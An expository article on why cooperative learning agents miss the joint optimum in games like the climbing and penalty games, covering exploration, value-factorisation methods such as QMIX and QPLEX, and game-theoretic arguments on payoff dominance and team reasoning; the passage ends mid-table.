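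| Agents in the team | Chance that all teammates play their part | Value of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 1.8 |

In teams of six or more, the agent learns to call the task off, although every teammate has learned its part and performs it nine times out of ten. Going ahead stays worthwhile in a team of ten only if each agent explores less than about 5.5% of the time, and in a team of a hundred, less than about 0.5%. Matignon and colleagues reduced exploration in this way in a simulation where 270 small actuators move an object across a surface. Each agent explored with probability 0.0005, so at least one agent still explored in about one step in eight.

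Exploring less makes the optimum harder to find, and agents can't learn its value until they have found it. Suppose that reaching it requires every agent to switch to a new action in the same round, and that an exploring agent picks one of three actions at random. At e = 0.1, two agents try the right combination about once in 900 rounds, and five agents about once in 24 million. A large team therefore has to explore little to judge the optimal action fairly, but a lot to discover it. Random rewards make the problem worse. In a many-player penalty game with random rewards, plain Q-learning's success rate fell from 98% with three agents to 6% with four, though without that randomness it coped with five.

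### How much depends on the exploration schedule

A natural compromise is to explore a lot at first and less later. Matignon and colleagues tested how sensitive this approach is to the exploration schedule, using independent Q-learners in the penalty game with k = −100. They had the agents choose actions by the Boltzmann rule and multiplied the temperature by a fixed factor after every round. They ran 1,000 trials of 3,000 rounds for each schedule.

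| Starting temperature | Factor per round | Trials that ended at an optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 61.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.995 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 0.997 | 96.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.998 | 73.4% |
| 500 | 0.995 | 85.3% |
| 100 | 0.995 | 84.8% |

The game and the learning algorithm are the same in every row, yet success ranges from 0% to 96.6%. Success depends much more on the speed of cooling than on the starting temperature, which has little effect. With a cooling factor of 0.9, the temperature falls below 1 after about 80 rounds, when the agents have seen little except the results of random play. With a factor of 0.998, it is still about 12 after 3,000 rounds, so the agents are probably still exploring heavily when the trial ends.

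Slow cooling probably helps because it gives the agents time to break the tie between a and c. With k = −100, a is worth more than c by 110 times the difference between the teammate's probabilities of playing them. If agent 2 happens to play a 20% of the time and c 15%, agent 1 values a 5.5 points above c. Agent 1 then becomes more likely to play a, which strengthens agent 2's tendency to play a. This feedback needs a long period at intermediate temperatures, because random choice overwhelms it at high temperatures and the agents hardly ever try a or c at very low ones.

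These results qualify Claus and Boutilier's finding that a penalty of −100 almost rules out reaching the optimum. Their plots used cooling factors of 0.9 and 0.99, which were the two least successful settings in Matignon and colleagues' experiment. A heavy penalty therefore doesn't by itself prevent agents from reaching the optimum. But nobody could have known beforehand that 0.997 would work and 0.998 would do much worse, and Matignon and colleagues say they tuned their schedules largely by intuition and trial and error. Even with the best schedule they found, plain Q-learning reached the optimum of the climbing game in only 16% of trials.

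### Evidence from deep learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of values with a neural network, which lets agents handle far larger tasks. The network still estimates an average over what teammates do, so we have no reason to expect the problem to disappear. In *CURO*, Shi and Liu (2022) found relative overgeneralization both in algorithms that learn values and in those that adjust policies directly. Their remedy first trains agents on versions of the task with an altered reward. It improved results for HAPPO and HATRPO, and for QMIX, which combines one value per agent into a team value. In *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) also report that agents learning in isolation undervalue optimal joint actions.

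*Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* explains that methods that follow the gradient of the reward are vulnerable in games with continuous actions because they search only near the agents' current actions. For example, the two-quadratics game has a low, broad peak at (−5, −5) and a high, narrow one at (5, 5). If the teammate picks uniformly from the range −5 to 5, playing −5 averages about −3.0 and playing 5 averages about −3.9, so the action for the lower peak looks better. If the teammate picks uniformly from the whole range of −10 to 10, playing −5 averages −5.2 and playing 5 averages −3.9, so the optimal action looks better. Whether the optimal action looks bad depends on where the teammate explores as well as on how much.

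*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* attributes the problem to agents that adapt too cautiously to noisy or misaligned partners. It finds that agents coordinate better when they give extra weight to good outcomes. This supports the diagnosis, because the extra weight directly changes how agents average outcomes.

It is harder to tell how often the problem arises in richer tasks, because a high score does not prove that agents have learned to rely on one another. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) paired leading agents with human players and with learned models of humans in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Teams could score well while depending little on each other's actions.

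In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) controlled for this by checking what each task requires. In their grid world, agents have to reach exits past coloured laser beams. A beam kills any agent of a different colour that enters it. An agent of the same colour blocks the beam, so teammates can pass behind it. The team gets 1 for each agent that exits, another 1 if all of them do, and −1 for a death. For every layout, they used a logic solver to determine whether the agents could all get out without help.

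They trained five deep learning algorithms on small grids with two agents and one laser. On layouts where both agents could get out without help, they rarely helped each other. Of the 178,353 test episodes in which both got out, only 161 (0.09%) included any help. Help earns nothing extra on these layouts, so this is not yet a failure. But after training on 500 layouts that require help, both agents got out in only 0.1% of test episodes on such layouts, compared with 70.2% when they were trained and tested on layouts that don't require it. Typically, the agent that could leave without help did so. In 90% of the episodes in which only one agent got out, the other was still alive when time ran out and had never crossed the beam.

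Relative overgeneralization would predict that the agents stay put. A death subtracts 1 from the reward and a successful crossing adds at most 2, so if we ignore discounting, crossing is better on average than staying put only if the teammate blocks the beam more than a third of the time. A teammate that is still exploring will rarely stand in the right square at the right moment. Molinghen and colleagues do not claim that this is the cause, and their experiment does not distinguish it from too short a training period, too little exploration, or the difficulty of learning that an unrewarded step into the beam contributed to a later reward. They also tuned each algorithm to maximise the share of agents that exit, which rises even when one agent leaves the other behind.

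## When a team's value is split into one value per agent

Engineers often train a team in a simulator, where one program has access to every agent's observations and actions. This program can learn a value for each joint action, and in the climbing game it would soon learn that (a, a) is worth 11. Once deployed, however, the agents may be unable to communicate, so each must choose its action using only its own observations. Researchers call this arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution.

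The program therefore has to turn the joint value into something that each agent can use by itself. Value factorisation gives each agent i a value Qᵢ for its own actions and adjusts these values until together they match the joint value Q. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named the condition that such a split must meet "individual-global-max":

argmax Q(u₁, …, uₙ) = (argmax Q₁(u₁), …, argmax Qₙ(uₙ))

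Here uᵢ is agent i's action, and "argmax" stands for the action with the highest value. The values must lead to the best joint action when every agent takes the action it values most. Such values exist in any game with a single optimum. In the climbing game, for example, both agents could value a at 1 and the other actions at 0. It is hard to find such values without already knowing the optimum.

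Agents can still miss the joint optimum when a network with information about the whole team evaluates their choices during training. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* includes three algorithms that train this way (MADDPG, COMA and MAA2C). In the climbing game they averaged 170 to 185 over 25 rounds, or about 7 a round, which is the reward at the inferior equilibrium. In the penalty game, they got 2 a round when k was −25 or lower.

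### Adding the agents' values

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced VDN, the simplest split, after finding that independent learners and a fully centralised learner both did poorly. VDN represents the joint value as a sum, Q₁(u₁) + Q₂(u₂). A sum always meets the individual-global-max condition, because it is largest when each agent maximises its own term, but it also has to resemble the real payoffs.

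Suppose the training data contain each of the nine joint actions of the climbing game equally often, and we choose the values that minimise the total squared error. The best additive estimate for a cell is then the average of its row, plus the average of its column, minus the average of the whole matrix (−3.44). For (a, a) this is −6.33 − 6.33 + 3.44 = −9.22. The full set of estimates is:

| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | a | b | c |
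|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | −9.22 | −10.56 | 0.78 |
| **b** | −8.56 | −9.89 | 1.44 |
| **c** | −1.22 | −2.56 | 8.78 |

The fitted value of (a, a) is −9.22, although its true value is 11, and the fitted value of (c, c) is 8.78, although its true value is 5, so both agents choose c.

The row and column averages are the same values that independent learners learn with a random teammate. This follows from a formula that *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) derives for the additive fit when agents choose their actions independently during data collection. In a one-step game, each agent's value for an action is its average reward against the teammates' mix of actions, plus a constant. VDN therefore ranks the actions just as independent learners would, even though its training uses every agent's actions.

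### Monotonic mixing

*QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a mixing network, which computes the joint value from the agents' values. The only restriction is that raising an agent's value may never lower the joint value (∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0), so the agents still maximise the joint value when each maximises its own. The mixing network meets this restriction because its weights are non-negative. A second network sets those weights according to the state of the environment.

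A two-step game from the same paper shows QMIX's gain over VDN. Agent 1 first picks one of two reward matrices. In one, every joint action gives a reward of 7. In the other, the reward is 8 if both agents choose the second action, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best additive fit estimates the 8 as only 6.5, so a team trained with VDN takes the 7, while one trained with QMIX gets the 8.

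However, QMIX cannot represent the climbing game. As *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, monotonic mixing requires each agent to rank its own actions the same way whatever the other agents do. In the climbing game, agent 1's ranking has to change, because its best reply to a is a and its best reply to b is b. Engineering problems can have the same structure. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) analyses two agents that can each repair a component or do nothing. If one working component is enough, a repair is worth its cost only when the other agent does nothing.

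With equal weight on all nine cells, the monotonic table closest to the climbing game gives (c, c) its correct value of 5 and (a, a) a value of 4.25, so the agents choose c here too.

### A limit of representation, and how the data affect it

These calculations use the exact values of all nine payoffs, so more or better data would not help. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) stress in *Weighted QMIX* that this limit is separate from exploration. Relative overgeneralization comes from averaging over what teammates happen to do, but QMIX can pick the wrong joint action even when it has the true values.

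Their own example of this is mistaken, though. They use a matrix from Son and colleagues in which the agents get 8 if both play A, −12 if only one does and 0 otherwise. The fit they print for it scores (A, A) at −12, with a squared error of 400. A monotonic table with 8 for (A, A) and −6 everywhere else has an error of 288, and it leads the agents to the optimum. When Son and colleagues trained QMIX on this game with random actions, it scored (A, A) at about −8 and missed the optimum, so training must have stopped at an inferior fit. The climbing game is a sounder example, since even the best monotonic fit favours (c, c).

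In practice, joint actions don't get equal weight. QMIX trains on a replay buffer, a store of recent experience, so each joint action counts in proportion to how often the agents took it. Suppose each agent in the climbing game favours a and picks at random in 5% of rounds. The additive fit then scores (a, a) at about 10.9, close to its true value. If they favour b instead, the fit scores (b, b) at about 7 and (a, a) at about −63. A restricted table can't match every true value, and its errors tend to fall on the joint actions the team seldom tries.

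This also means more exploration can do harm. *MAVEN* (2019) derives a bound under which, for a fixed training time, exploring more lowers QMIX's chance of learning the optimal action. Rashid and colleagues saw a similar effect in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of video-game battles in which each agent controls one unit. On a map with 24 agents, their method succeeded whether exploration decreased over 50,000 steps or a million, but QMIX did not succeed with both schedules.

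### QTRAN and QPLEX

Son and colleagues' method, QTRAN, learns an unrestricted joint value as well as the agents' separate values, and ties the two together with constraints. At the joint action that the agents currently favour, their values must add up to the joint value. Everywhere else, the sum must be at least as high as the joint value. (A further term corrects for what the agents cannot observe.)

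In the climbing game, both agents could value a at 5.5, b at 3.5 and c at 2.5. The sum at (a, a) is then 11, which is correct. The sum at (a, b) is 9 instead of −30, but this does no harm because the agents don't choose (a, b). The constraints can be satisfied only if the agents favour the optimum, (a, a). If they favoured (b, b), for example, the sum there would have to be 7 and the sum at (a, a) at least 11, so at least one agent would value a above b.

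QTRAN's weakness is that it enforces the constraints through penalties in its training objective, so they hold only approximately. It solved Son and colleagues' matrix but came last in a comparison of methods on 17 StarCraft tasks in *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020). *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) also notes that QTRAN's proofs do not show that it can represent every joint value that meets the individual-global-max condition.

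QPLEX can, and it builds the condition into the network itself. It writes the joint value as

Q = V + λ₁A₁ + λ₂A₂

where V is the value of the favoured joint action, and Aᵢ is how far agent i's action falls short of its own favourite, so it is zero or negative. The weights λᵢ are positive and may depend on the whole joint action. For the climbing game, set V to 11 and let b and c each fall short by 1. At (a, b), a weight of 41 on agent 2's shortfall gives −30. At (b, b), weights of 2 and 2 give 7.

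With uniform data, Wang and colleagues' method found the optimum in a harder version of Son and colleagues' matrix game, but VDN and QMIX did not. Larger networks for the weights converged faster in that game but are harder to train on complex tasks, so Wang and colleagues used a small one for StarCraft.

A method that can represent the right answer may still fail to find it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that QPLEX has several suboptimal "stable points", joint actions that training does not leave once the agents favour them. The formula suggests that this happens because no joint action can score higher than (b, b) while both agents favour b, so QPLEX has to record the payoff of 11 for (a, a) as roughly 7. Agents that rarely explore try (a, a) too seldom for this error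 to matter much. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) achieves the same full range with a simpler layer on top of VDN or QMIX, but the same limit on scores applies to any method that always meets the condition.

### Weighted QMIX

Rashid and colleagues keep the monotonic mixing but change how much each error counts. Their method also learns an unrestricted joint value, which it uses as the target. If the mixed value of a joint action is below the target, the error gets full weight, because that joint action might be the optimum. If the mixed value is above the target, the error gets a smaller weight α. A second version gives full weight only to the best joint action and α to all others, though in large tasks the method can only estimate which one is best.

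Rashid and colleagues state theorems that, for both weightings, some α makes the fit recover the best joint action in any game. But Tao and colleagues found a game in which no α does so for the second weighting, and the same is true of the climbing game. There, when (a, a) has full weight, the other eight cells have weight α. For the agents to choose a, the squared errors in those eight cells must add up to at least 1,460 before weighting. A monotonic table that scores (a, a), (a, c), (c, a) and (c, c) all at 11 has errors of only 1,191 in those cells, and in this table both agents rank c above a. Changing α does not help, because it multiplies both totals. The first weighting does even worse in this game, because with a very small α its best fit leads the agents to (b, a), which is worth −30.

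The method has still done well in several experiments, including Wang and colleagues' harder matrix. But it did worse than plain QMIX on one difficult StarCraft map, and Rashid and colleagues attribute this partly to the design of the unrestricted network.

### Coordination graphs

A coordination graph adds a payoff table Qᵢⱼ for each pair of agents it links, so the joint value is the sum of all Qᵢ and all Qᵢⱼ. With two agents, the table for their link can hold the whole climbing matrix, so the sum can represent it exactly. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions wind farms and sensor networks as suitable applications of coordination graphs.

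The drawback is that agents can no longer maximise separately when they act, and usually have to exchange messages to find the best combination. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) describes a graph with a single link that can represent a joint value exactly, even though agents that choose greedily on their own miss the best joint action.

Splitting the value into one table per pair of agents is not always enough. *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) tests a game in which the reward depends on how many of four agents choose action B. Tables for pairs can only produce rewards that are quadratic in that number, so they cannot represent a reward of 1 if all four choose B and 0 otherwise. Tables for larger groups can represent more but may be harder to fit. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that, in a many-agent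 version of the climbing game, tables for all pairs ranked the optimum correctly, while tables for all groups of three gave it a large negative value.

### Starting without the penalty

CURO, Shi and Liu's curriculum, makes the task easier at first without changing the algorithm. It reduces or removes the penalty for miscoordination, trains the agents until they do well, and then restores the penalty. The agents keep their learned values and, if the algorithm uses one, their replay buffer. The buffer still contains examples of successful coordination, and without them frequent penalties can quickly undo what the agents have learned.

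This suits the penalty game. With k = 0, actions a and c have higher averages than b against a random teammate, so the first stage steers the agents towards an optimum. It is less promising in the climbing game, where b still has the higher average for agent 1 after we replace each −30 with 0 (4.3, against 3.7 for a). Shi and Liu also note that the method requires a reward with an explicit penalty to reduce.

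### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removes QMIX's monotonicity restriction. The mixing network can then fit any payoffs, but the agents' individual highest-valued actions may not form the best joint action, and this version fails when trained on uniformly random data. It found the optimum in two test matrices when the agents mostly took their highest-valued actions during training. QMIX found only a joint action with a payoff of 10 in one of these matrices, where the optimum has a payoff of 12 and five other joint actions have a payoff of 10.

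Hu and colleagues also claim to prove that, when agents explore little, training moves away from any exact fit in which the agents favour the wrong actions. This cannot be right as stated. Their training objective is a weighted sum of squared errors, which is never negative and equals zero at every exact fit, so no change from an exact fit can lower it. The experimental results don't depend on the proof, but they don't show why the method works. It beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN in StarCraft and a football simulator, but in those tests it also used a different learning target and a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

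Tao and colleagues fit the values in several rounds. After each round, their method subtracts the value of the joint action just chosen from all the joint values and sets negative results to zero. If the first round of the climbing game ends at (c, c), the second round's targets are 6 for (a, a), 2 for (b, b), 1 for (b, c) and 0 for everything else. With the penalties gone, even an additive fit picks (a, a). However, the agents lose some independence, because each must know the joint action from the previous round and the stopping rule compares joint values.

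In *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) say that value factorisation lacks theoretical guarantees, and build instead on methods such as MAPPO that adjust policies directly.

### Results in predator-prey and StarCraft

The standard larger test is a hunt on a grid. Predators catch a prey if at least two of them attack it at the same moment, and the team pays a penalty if one attacks alone. In Shi and Liu's version, a catch earns 10 and a lone attack costs 2, so a predator with one teammate nearby gains from attacking only if the teammate joins in more than one time in six. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) reports that VDN, QMIX and independent learners all ended with a return of 0 in a hunt with eight predators, while agents with a coordination graph learned to catch prey. Later tests made the task harder:

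| Test | Learned to hunt | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Rashid and colleagues: 8 predators, penalty 2 | Weighted QMIX, QTRAN | QMIX, QPLEX |
| Shi and Liu: 16 predators, 3 needed per catch, penalty 2 | QMIX with CURO | QMIX, QPLEX, Weighted QMIX |
| Tao and colleagues: 8 predators, penalty 5 | Multi-round fitting | Earlier methods, including QPLEX and Weighted QMIX |

In each row, the paper's own method is among those that succeeded, and no study has compared CURO with multi-round fitting. The failures are more informative than the successes, because QMIX and QPLEX failed in all three studies. When there was no penalty, every method in Tao and colleagues' comparison did well.

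The methods rank differently on StarCraft. Tao and colleagues found that multi-round fitting came first or close to it in six scenarios, plain QMIX in three, and QPLEX and Weighted QMIX in one each. But the standard StarCraft reward hardly tests this kind of coordination, because agents earn rewards for damaging the enemy and lose nothing when their own units die. When Shi and Liu added a penalty for such losses, QMIX and QPLEX learned nothing useful on any of four maps, Weighted QMIX succeeded on one, and QMIX trained with CURO won nearly every battle on all four.

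## What rational teammates can expect of one another

Learning agents miss the optimum of the climbing game partly because their teammates explore, and partly because they store values in a form that cannot hold the payoffs. Neither cause applies to two agents that know the whole matrix and reason without error. If each also knows that the other is rational, it seems that each could count on the other to play its part in the optimum. That doesn't follow, even in a much easier game:

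| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2 | 0 |
| **Low** | 0 | 1 |

Game theorists call this Hi-Lo. Both (High, High) and (Low, Low) are equilibria, and the first is obviously better. *Explaining Strategic Coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) gives the example of doubles partners in tennis. They are twice as likely to win the point if both choose a wide serve as if both choose the centre line, and they have no chance if the server aims for one while the partner prepares for the other.

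Colman and colleagues set out the two assumptions that game theorists normally make. The payoff matrix is common knowledge, meaning that both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. It is also common knowledge that both agents are rational, in the sense that each picks the action with the highest expected payoff given what it believes. From these assumptions an agent can reason as follows:

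1. High is a best reply for me only if my teammate plays High with a probability of at least 1/3.
2. My teammate is rational, so it will play High only if it thinks I will play High with at least that probability.
3. My teammate knows that I am rational, so it will think so only if it believes that I may expect High from it.

Each further step adds another layer of expectation, but none gives a reason to expect High in the first place. The same layers can support Low. If both agents expect Low, expect each other to expect Low, and so on, then both play Low. All these beliefs are correct, and neither agent has made a mistake.

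John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a game has exactly one rational solution, that solution must be a Nash equilibrium, because each player could predict the other's action and would choose a best reply to it. Their argument doesn't help here because they assumed that there is only one rational solution.

In the climbing game, common knowledge of rationality rules out no actions. It rules out an action only if that action isn't a best reply to any belief about a rational teammate. For both agents, a is a best reply to a, and b to b. Agent 2's c is a best reply to agent 1's c, and agent 1's c is a best reply if agent 2 is equally likely to play a or b. Two rational agents could therefore end up at (c, c), which isn't an equilibrium. One of them would have guessed wrong about the other, which rationality doesn't prevent.

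More concern for the teammate wouldn't help either, as Gold and Colman (2018) point out in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. If each agent maximises a weighted average of its own payoff and its teammate's, the Hi-Lo matrix stays the same whatever the weights, because the two payoffs in each cell are equal.

### Payoff dominance and focal points

In their standard 1988 work on equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed an extra axiom to solve the problem. It says that rational players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, if there is one, meaning the equilibrium that gives every player more than any other does. In a common-payoff game with a single optimum, that equilibrium is the optimum, so the axiom selects High in Hi-Lo and action a in the climbing game.

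The axiom does so by assuming the conclusion. Gold and Colman object that it does not explain why players choose as they do. They report that Harsanyi and Selten themselves regarded it as a temporary workaround, and Harsanyi later abandoned it.

Thomas Schelling had earlier suggested that players coordinate on focal points, outcomes that stand out from the rest. In his informal trials, people asked where they would meet a stranger in New York without prior arrangement most often named Grand Central Station. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, note that later experiments with money at stake have confirmed that people can coordinate this way.

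The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that a rational player has no reason to choose the 2 in Hi-Lo just because it stands out. An agent that notices the 2 still needs a reason to expect its teammate to act on noticing it too, and the teammate is in the same position. Focal points may well explain how people coordinate, but they don't show that a rational agent must do so. They matter most when several optima tie, because the agents then can't use the payoffs to choose between them and need a convention.

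### Starting from a random teammate

Another argument for High assumes that agent 1 has no idea what agent 2 will do. Agent 1 might then assign a probability of 1/2 to each of agent 2's actions. The expected reward is then 1 for High and 1/2 for Low, so agent 1 plays High and, by the same reasoning, so does agent 2.

Colman and colleagues reject this as a fallacy. If the argument were valid, agent 1 would know that agent 2 can follow it too and will certainly play High, which contradicts the probability of 1/2 that the argument began with. In Hi-Lo the contradiction doesn't change the conclusion, because High is also the best reply to a teammate that is certain to play High. In other games it can, as the climbing game shows.

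Level-k theory uses the same starting point to describe people who reason only a few steps ahead. In its most common version, a level-0 player picks each option with equal probability, a level-1 player chooses a best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses a best reply to level 1, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory, each player replies to a mixture of all lower levels. In Hi-Lo, level 1 plays High because 1 is more than 1/2, and every higher level plays High because the level below it does.

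In the climbing game, c has the highest average reward against a random teammate for both agents, so both play c at level 1. The higher levels follow from the matrix:

| Level of both agents | Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | c | 5 |
| 2 | b | c | 6 |
| 3 | b | b | 7 |
| 4 and above | b | b | 7 |

At level 2, agent 1 moves to b because its best reply to c is b, while agent 2 stays at c because its best reply to c is c. Agent 2 moves to b at level 3. Neither agent plays a at any level. Claus and Boutilier's learners took the same route over some 2,500 rounds, but here the agents follow it by reasoning alone, before either has acted.

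The result depends on what level 0 does. If level-0 agents favour a and split the rest of their choices evenly between b and c, a level-1 agent 1 chooses a only when they play it at least 61% of the time, and a level-1 agent 2 only when they play it at least 65% of the time. More steps of reasoning cannot make up for a bad starting belief, because (b, b) is an equilibrium and agents who reach it stay there under further best replies.

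Level-k theory is also flawed as an account of rationality because its players are usually wrong about one another. A level-3 agent assumes that its teammate stops at level 2, so when two level-3 agents play together, both are mistaken. Gold and Colman accept that the theory may describe behaviour but deny that this behaviour is rational by the standards of game theory.

### Risk dominance

Hi-Lo and a class of other games are easy for a player who starts by assuming that their teammate chooses at random. The reason involves Harsanyi and Selten's other criterion, risk dominance, which they meant for cases where players are unsure what the others will do.

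A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is the amount it loses if it alone switches actions. In a game with two players and two actions each, the equilibrium with the larger product of deviation losses risk-dominates the other. Roughly, a player needs less confidence in its partner to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium.

If such a game has a common payoff and two strict equilibria, meaning that any lone deviation lowers the reward, then the better equilibrium is always risk-dominant too. Call the actions A and B. Let the reward be x at (A, A), y at (B, B), m at (A, B) and n at (B, A), with x greater than y. Because both equilibria are strict, x and y are each greater than m and n. The products of deviation losses are

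at (A, A): (x − n)(x − m)

at (B, B): (y − m)(y − n)

Since x is greater than y, x − m is greater than y − m, and x − n is greater than y − n. All four differences are positive, so (x − m)(x − n) is greater than (y − m)(y − n), whatever the size of the penalty. In Hi-Lo the products are 4 and 1.

If both kinds of mismatch carry the same penalty, A is also the best reply to a teammate that picks at random. In Garrido-Merchán's game, the agents get K if both play 1, 0 if both play 0 and −P if they differ. An agent should play 1 if its teammate does so with a probability of at least P/(K + 2P), which is always below one half. With K = 1 and P = 100 the threshold is 49.8%, so an agent that thinks its teammate has a 51% chance of playing 0 should play 0 too. The agents can still get stuck at 0, but only if they have some reason to expect each other to play 0.

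The best-known conflict between payoff dominance and risk dominance is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can go after a hare alone. In the game theorist Robert Aumann's version, each gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A hunter who deviates from the stag equilibrium loses 1, and one who deviates from the hare equilibrium loses 7, so the products of the two hunters' losses are 1 and 49. The hare equilibrium has the larger product and is therefore risk-dominant, even though the stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant. A hunter should go for the stag only if the probability that the other will do so is at least 7/8.

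This conflict arises only when the hunters' payoffs can differ. If the hunters share whatever they catch, each gets 4 when only one goes for the stag. The products are then 25 for the stag and 9 for the hares, and the required probability falls from 7/8 to 3/8.

In common-payoff games, the problem therefore arises only with a third action or a third agent. In the climbing game, it is the third action, c. Without c, the products of the deviation losses are 41 × 41 = 1,681 for (a, a) and 37 × 37 = 1,369 for (b, b), so (a, a) is risk-dominant as well as better paid, and an agent would choose a if its teammate did so at least 47% of the time. With c available and the teammate still mixing between a and b, that threshold rises to about 73%, because c gives a safe 0, while against an even mix a averages −9.5 and b averages −11.5. Risk dominance compares only equilibria, so it leaves out c, the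 action that draws learners away from the optimum.

Adding a third agent can have the same effect with only two actions. Suppose three workers each decide whether to lift a heavy load. If all three lift, the team gets 10. If two lift, they drop the load and the team gets 0. If nobody lifts, the team gets 7. If only one lifts, the load doesn't move and the team gets 6 because of the wasted effort. Both "all lift" and "nobody lifts" are strict equilibria, but a lone deviation lowers the team's reward by 10 at the first and only 1 at the second. A worker whose two teammates choose at random averages 4 by lifting and 4.75 by not lifting, so a level-k reasoner at any level above 0 doesn't lift.

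### Team reasoning

In all of these arguments, an agent first predicts what its teammate will do and then chooses its reply. In team reasoning, as Gold and Colman describe it, an agent instead asks "What do we want?" and then what part it should play in achieving that. It looks for the joint action that is best for the team and, if there is exactly one, does its part. It therefore chooses High in Hi-Lo and action a in the climbing game. The economist Robert Sugden and the game theorist Michael Bacharach developed the two main versions of the theory.

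Bacharach allowed for teammates who may not reason this way. In his theory, each player is a team reasoner with probability ω, and team reasoners choose the plan that is best for the team on average, given that some players won't follow it. If everyone else plays b in the climbing game, team reasoners gain by playing a only when ω is above about 0.95, the same threshold as for two agents that shift probability from b to a together. At ω = 0.9, playing a earns about 3.6 on average, while playing b earns 7, so Bacharach's team reasoners would play b. In Hi-Lo, if everyone else plays Low, team reasoners should play High once ω is above 2/3. Team reasoning therefore removes the regress only among agents that are very sure their teammates are team reasoners too, at least in games with heavy penalties.

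Sugden's players are more cautious. They adopt team reasoning only if they have reason to believe that the others will too, and never when it would leave them personally worse off. With a common payoff, an agent is worse off only when the whole team is, so only the first condition makes them more cautious. In his later work, Sugden also counts a convention as a solution if it gives everyone more than they could guarantee themselves alone. In Hi-Lo, an agent can guarantee itself an average of 2/3 by playing High with probability 1/3, so (Low, Low), worth 1, qualifies. Gold and Colman observe that this version no longer singles out the best outcome.

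A deeper objection is that the theory doesn't show that a rational agent must think as a member of a team. Bacharach treats whether people do so as a psychological fact, while Sugden treats it as a choice that rationality permits but doesn't require. Gold and Colman consider the obstacles to proving that team reasoning is rational "probably insuperable". They instead defend the claim that if a player identifies with the team, it is rational for that player to do its part in the best outcome. This claim is weaker than the payoff-dominance axiom, but unlike the axiom, it gives a reason for choosing the best outcome. It also suits artificial teams better than human ones, because an engineer who programs every agent can build the shared way of reasoning into all of them.

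In *Rational Coordination Without Beliefs*, Colombo and Guala (2021) argue that an agent may ignore its teammates' beliefs when there is a uniquely best way to coordinate, and that this "belief-less" reasoning can justify some versions of team reasoning. An agent that reasoned this way in the climbing game would play *a*, and the team could lose 30 if its teammate did not do the same.

Colman and colleagues propose a further alternative, strong Stackelberg reasoning, in which each agent chooses as though its teammate could foresee the choice and reply to it. In the climbing game, action a then scores 11, b scores 7 and c at most 6, so both agents play a. The agents only reason as if their choices could be foreseen, and needn't believe it. With a common payoff, this amounts to judging each action by the best outcome it can lead to.

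### Whether to believe an announcement

Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, argued that in the stag hunt a promise cannot produce the expectation that a teammate will play its part, either. A hunter who plans to hunt the stag wants the other to do the same, because it then gets 9 instead of 0. But a hunter who plans to catch hares also wants the other to hunt the stag, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. Both have a motive to announce "stag", so neither can learn from the announcement what the other will do. This argument led Harsanyi to give up payoff dominance.

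The argument is much weaker when payoffs are identical. An agent in the climbing game that plans to play b has no reason to trick its teammate into playing a, because both would then lose 30. More generally, if the teammate believes an announcement and plays a best reply to it, an agent that announces its real plan gets the highest reward that the plan can yield, and no lie can improve on that. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

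Teammates with honest motives can still miss the joint optimum. If a teammate ignores all messages, an agent gains nothing by sending them. An agent that doubts its teammate will trust it may prefer the safer plan and announce it truthfully.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested Aumann's argument on 160 people at the University of Manchester. Each played ten rounds with a different partner every time. In half of the sessions, both players announced an intention before they chose Red or Blue. Two further sessions used a third game in which messages are self-signalling. In all three games, both players get 1,000 points if both choose Red, and a player who chooses Red alone gets 0:

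| Game | Both choose Blue | Blue alone | A player who plans Blue wants the other to choose | Agreements on Red that both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 800 each | 800 | Either | 137 of 148 |
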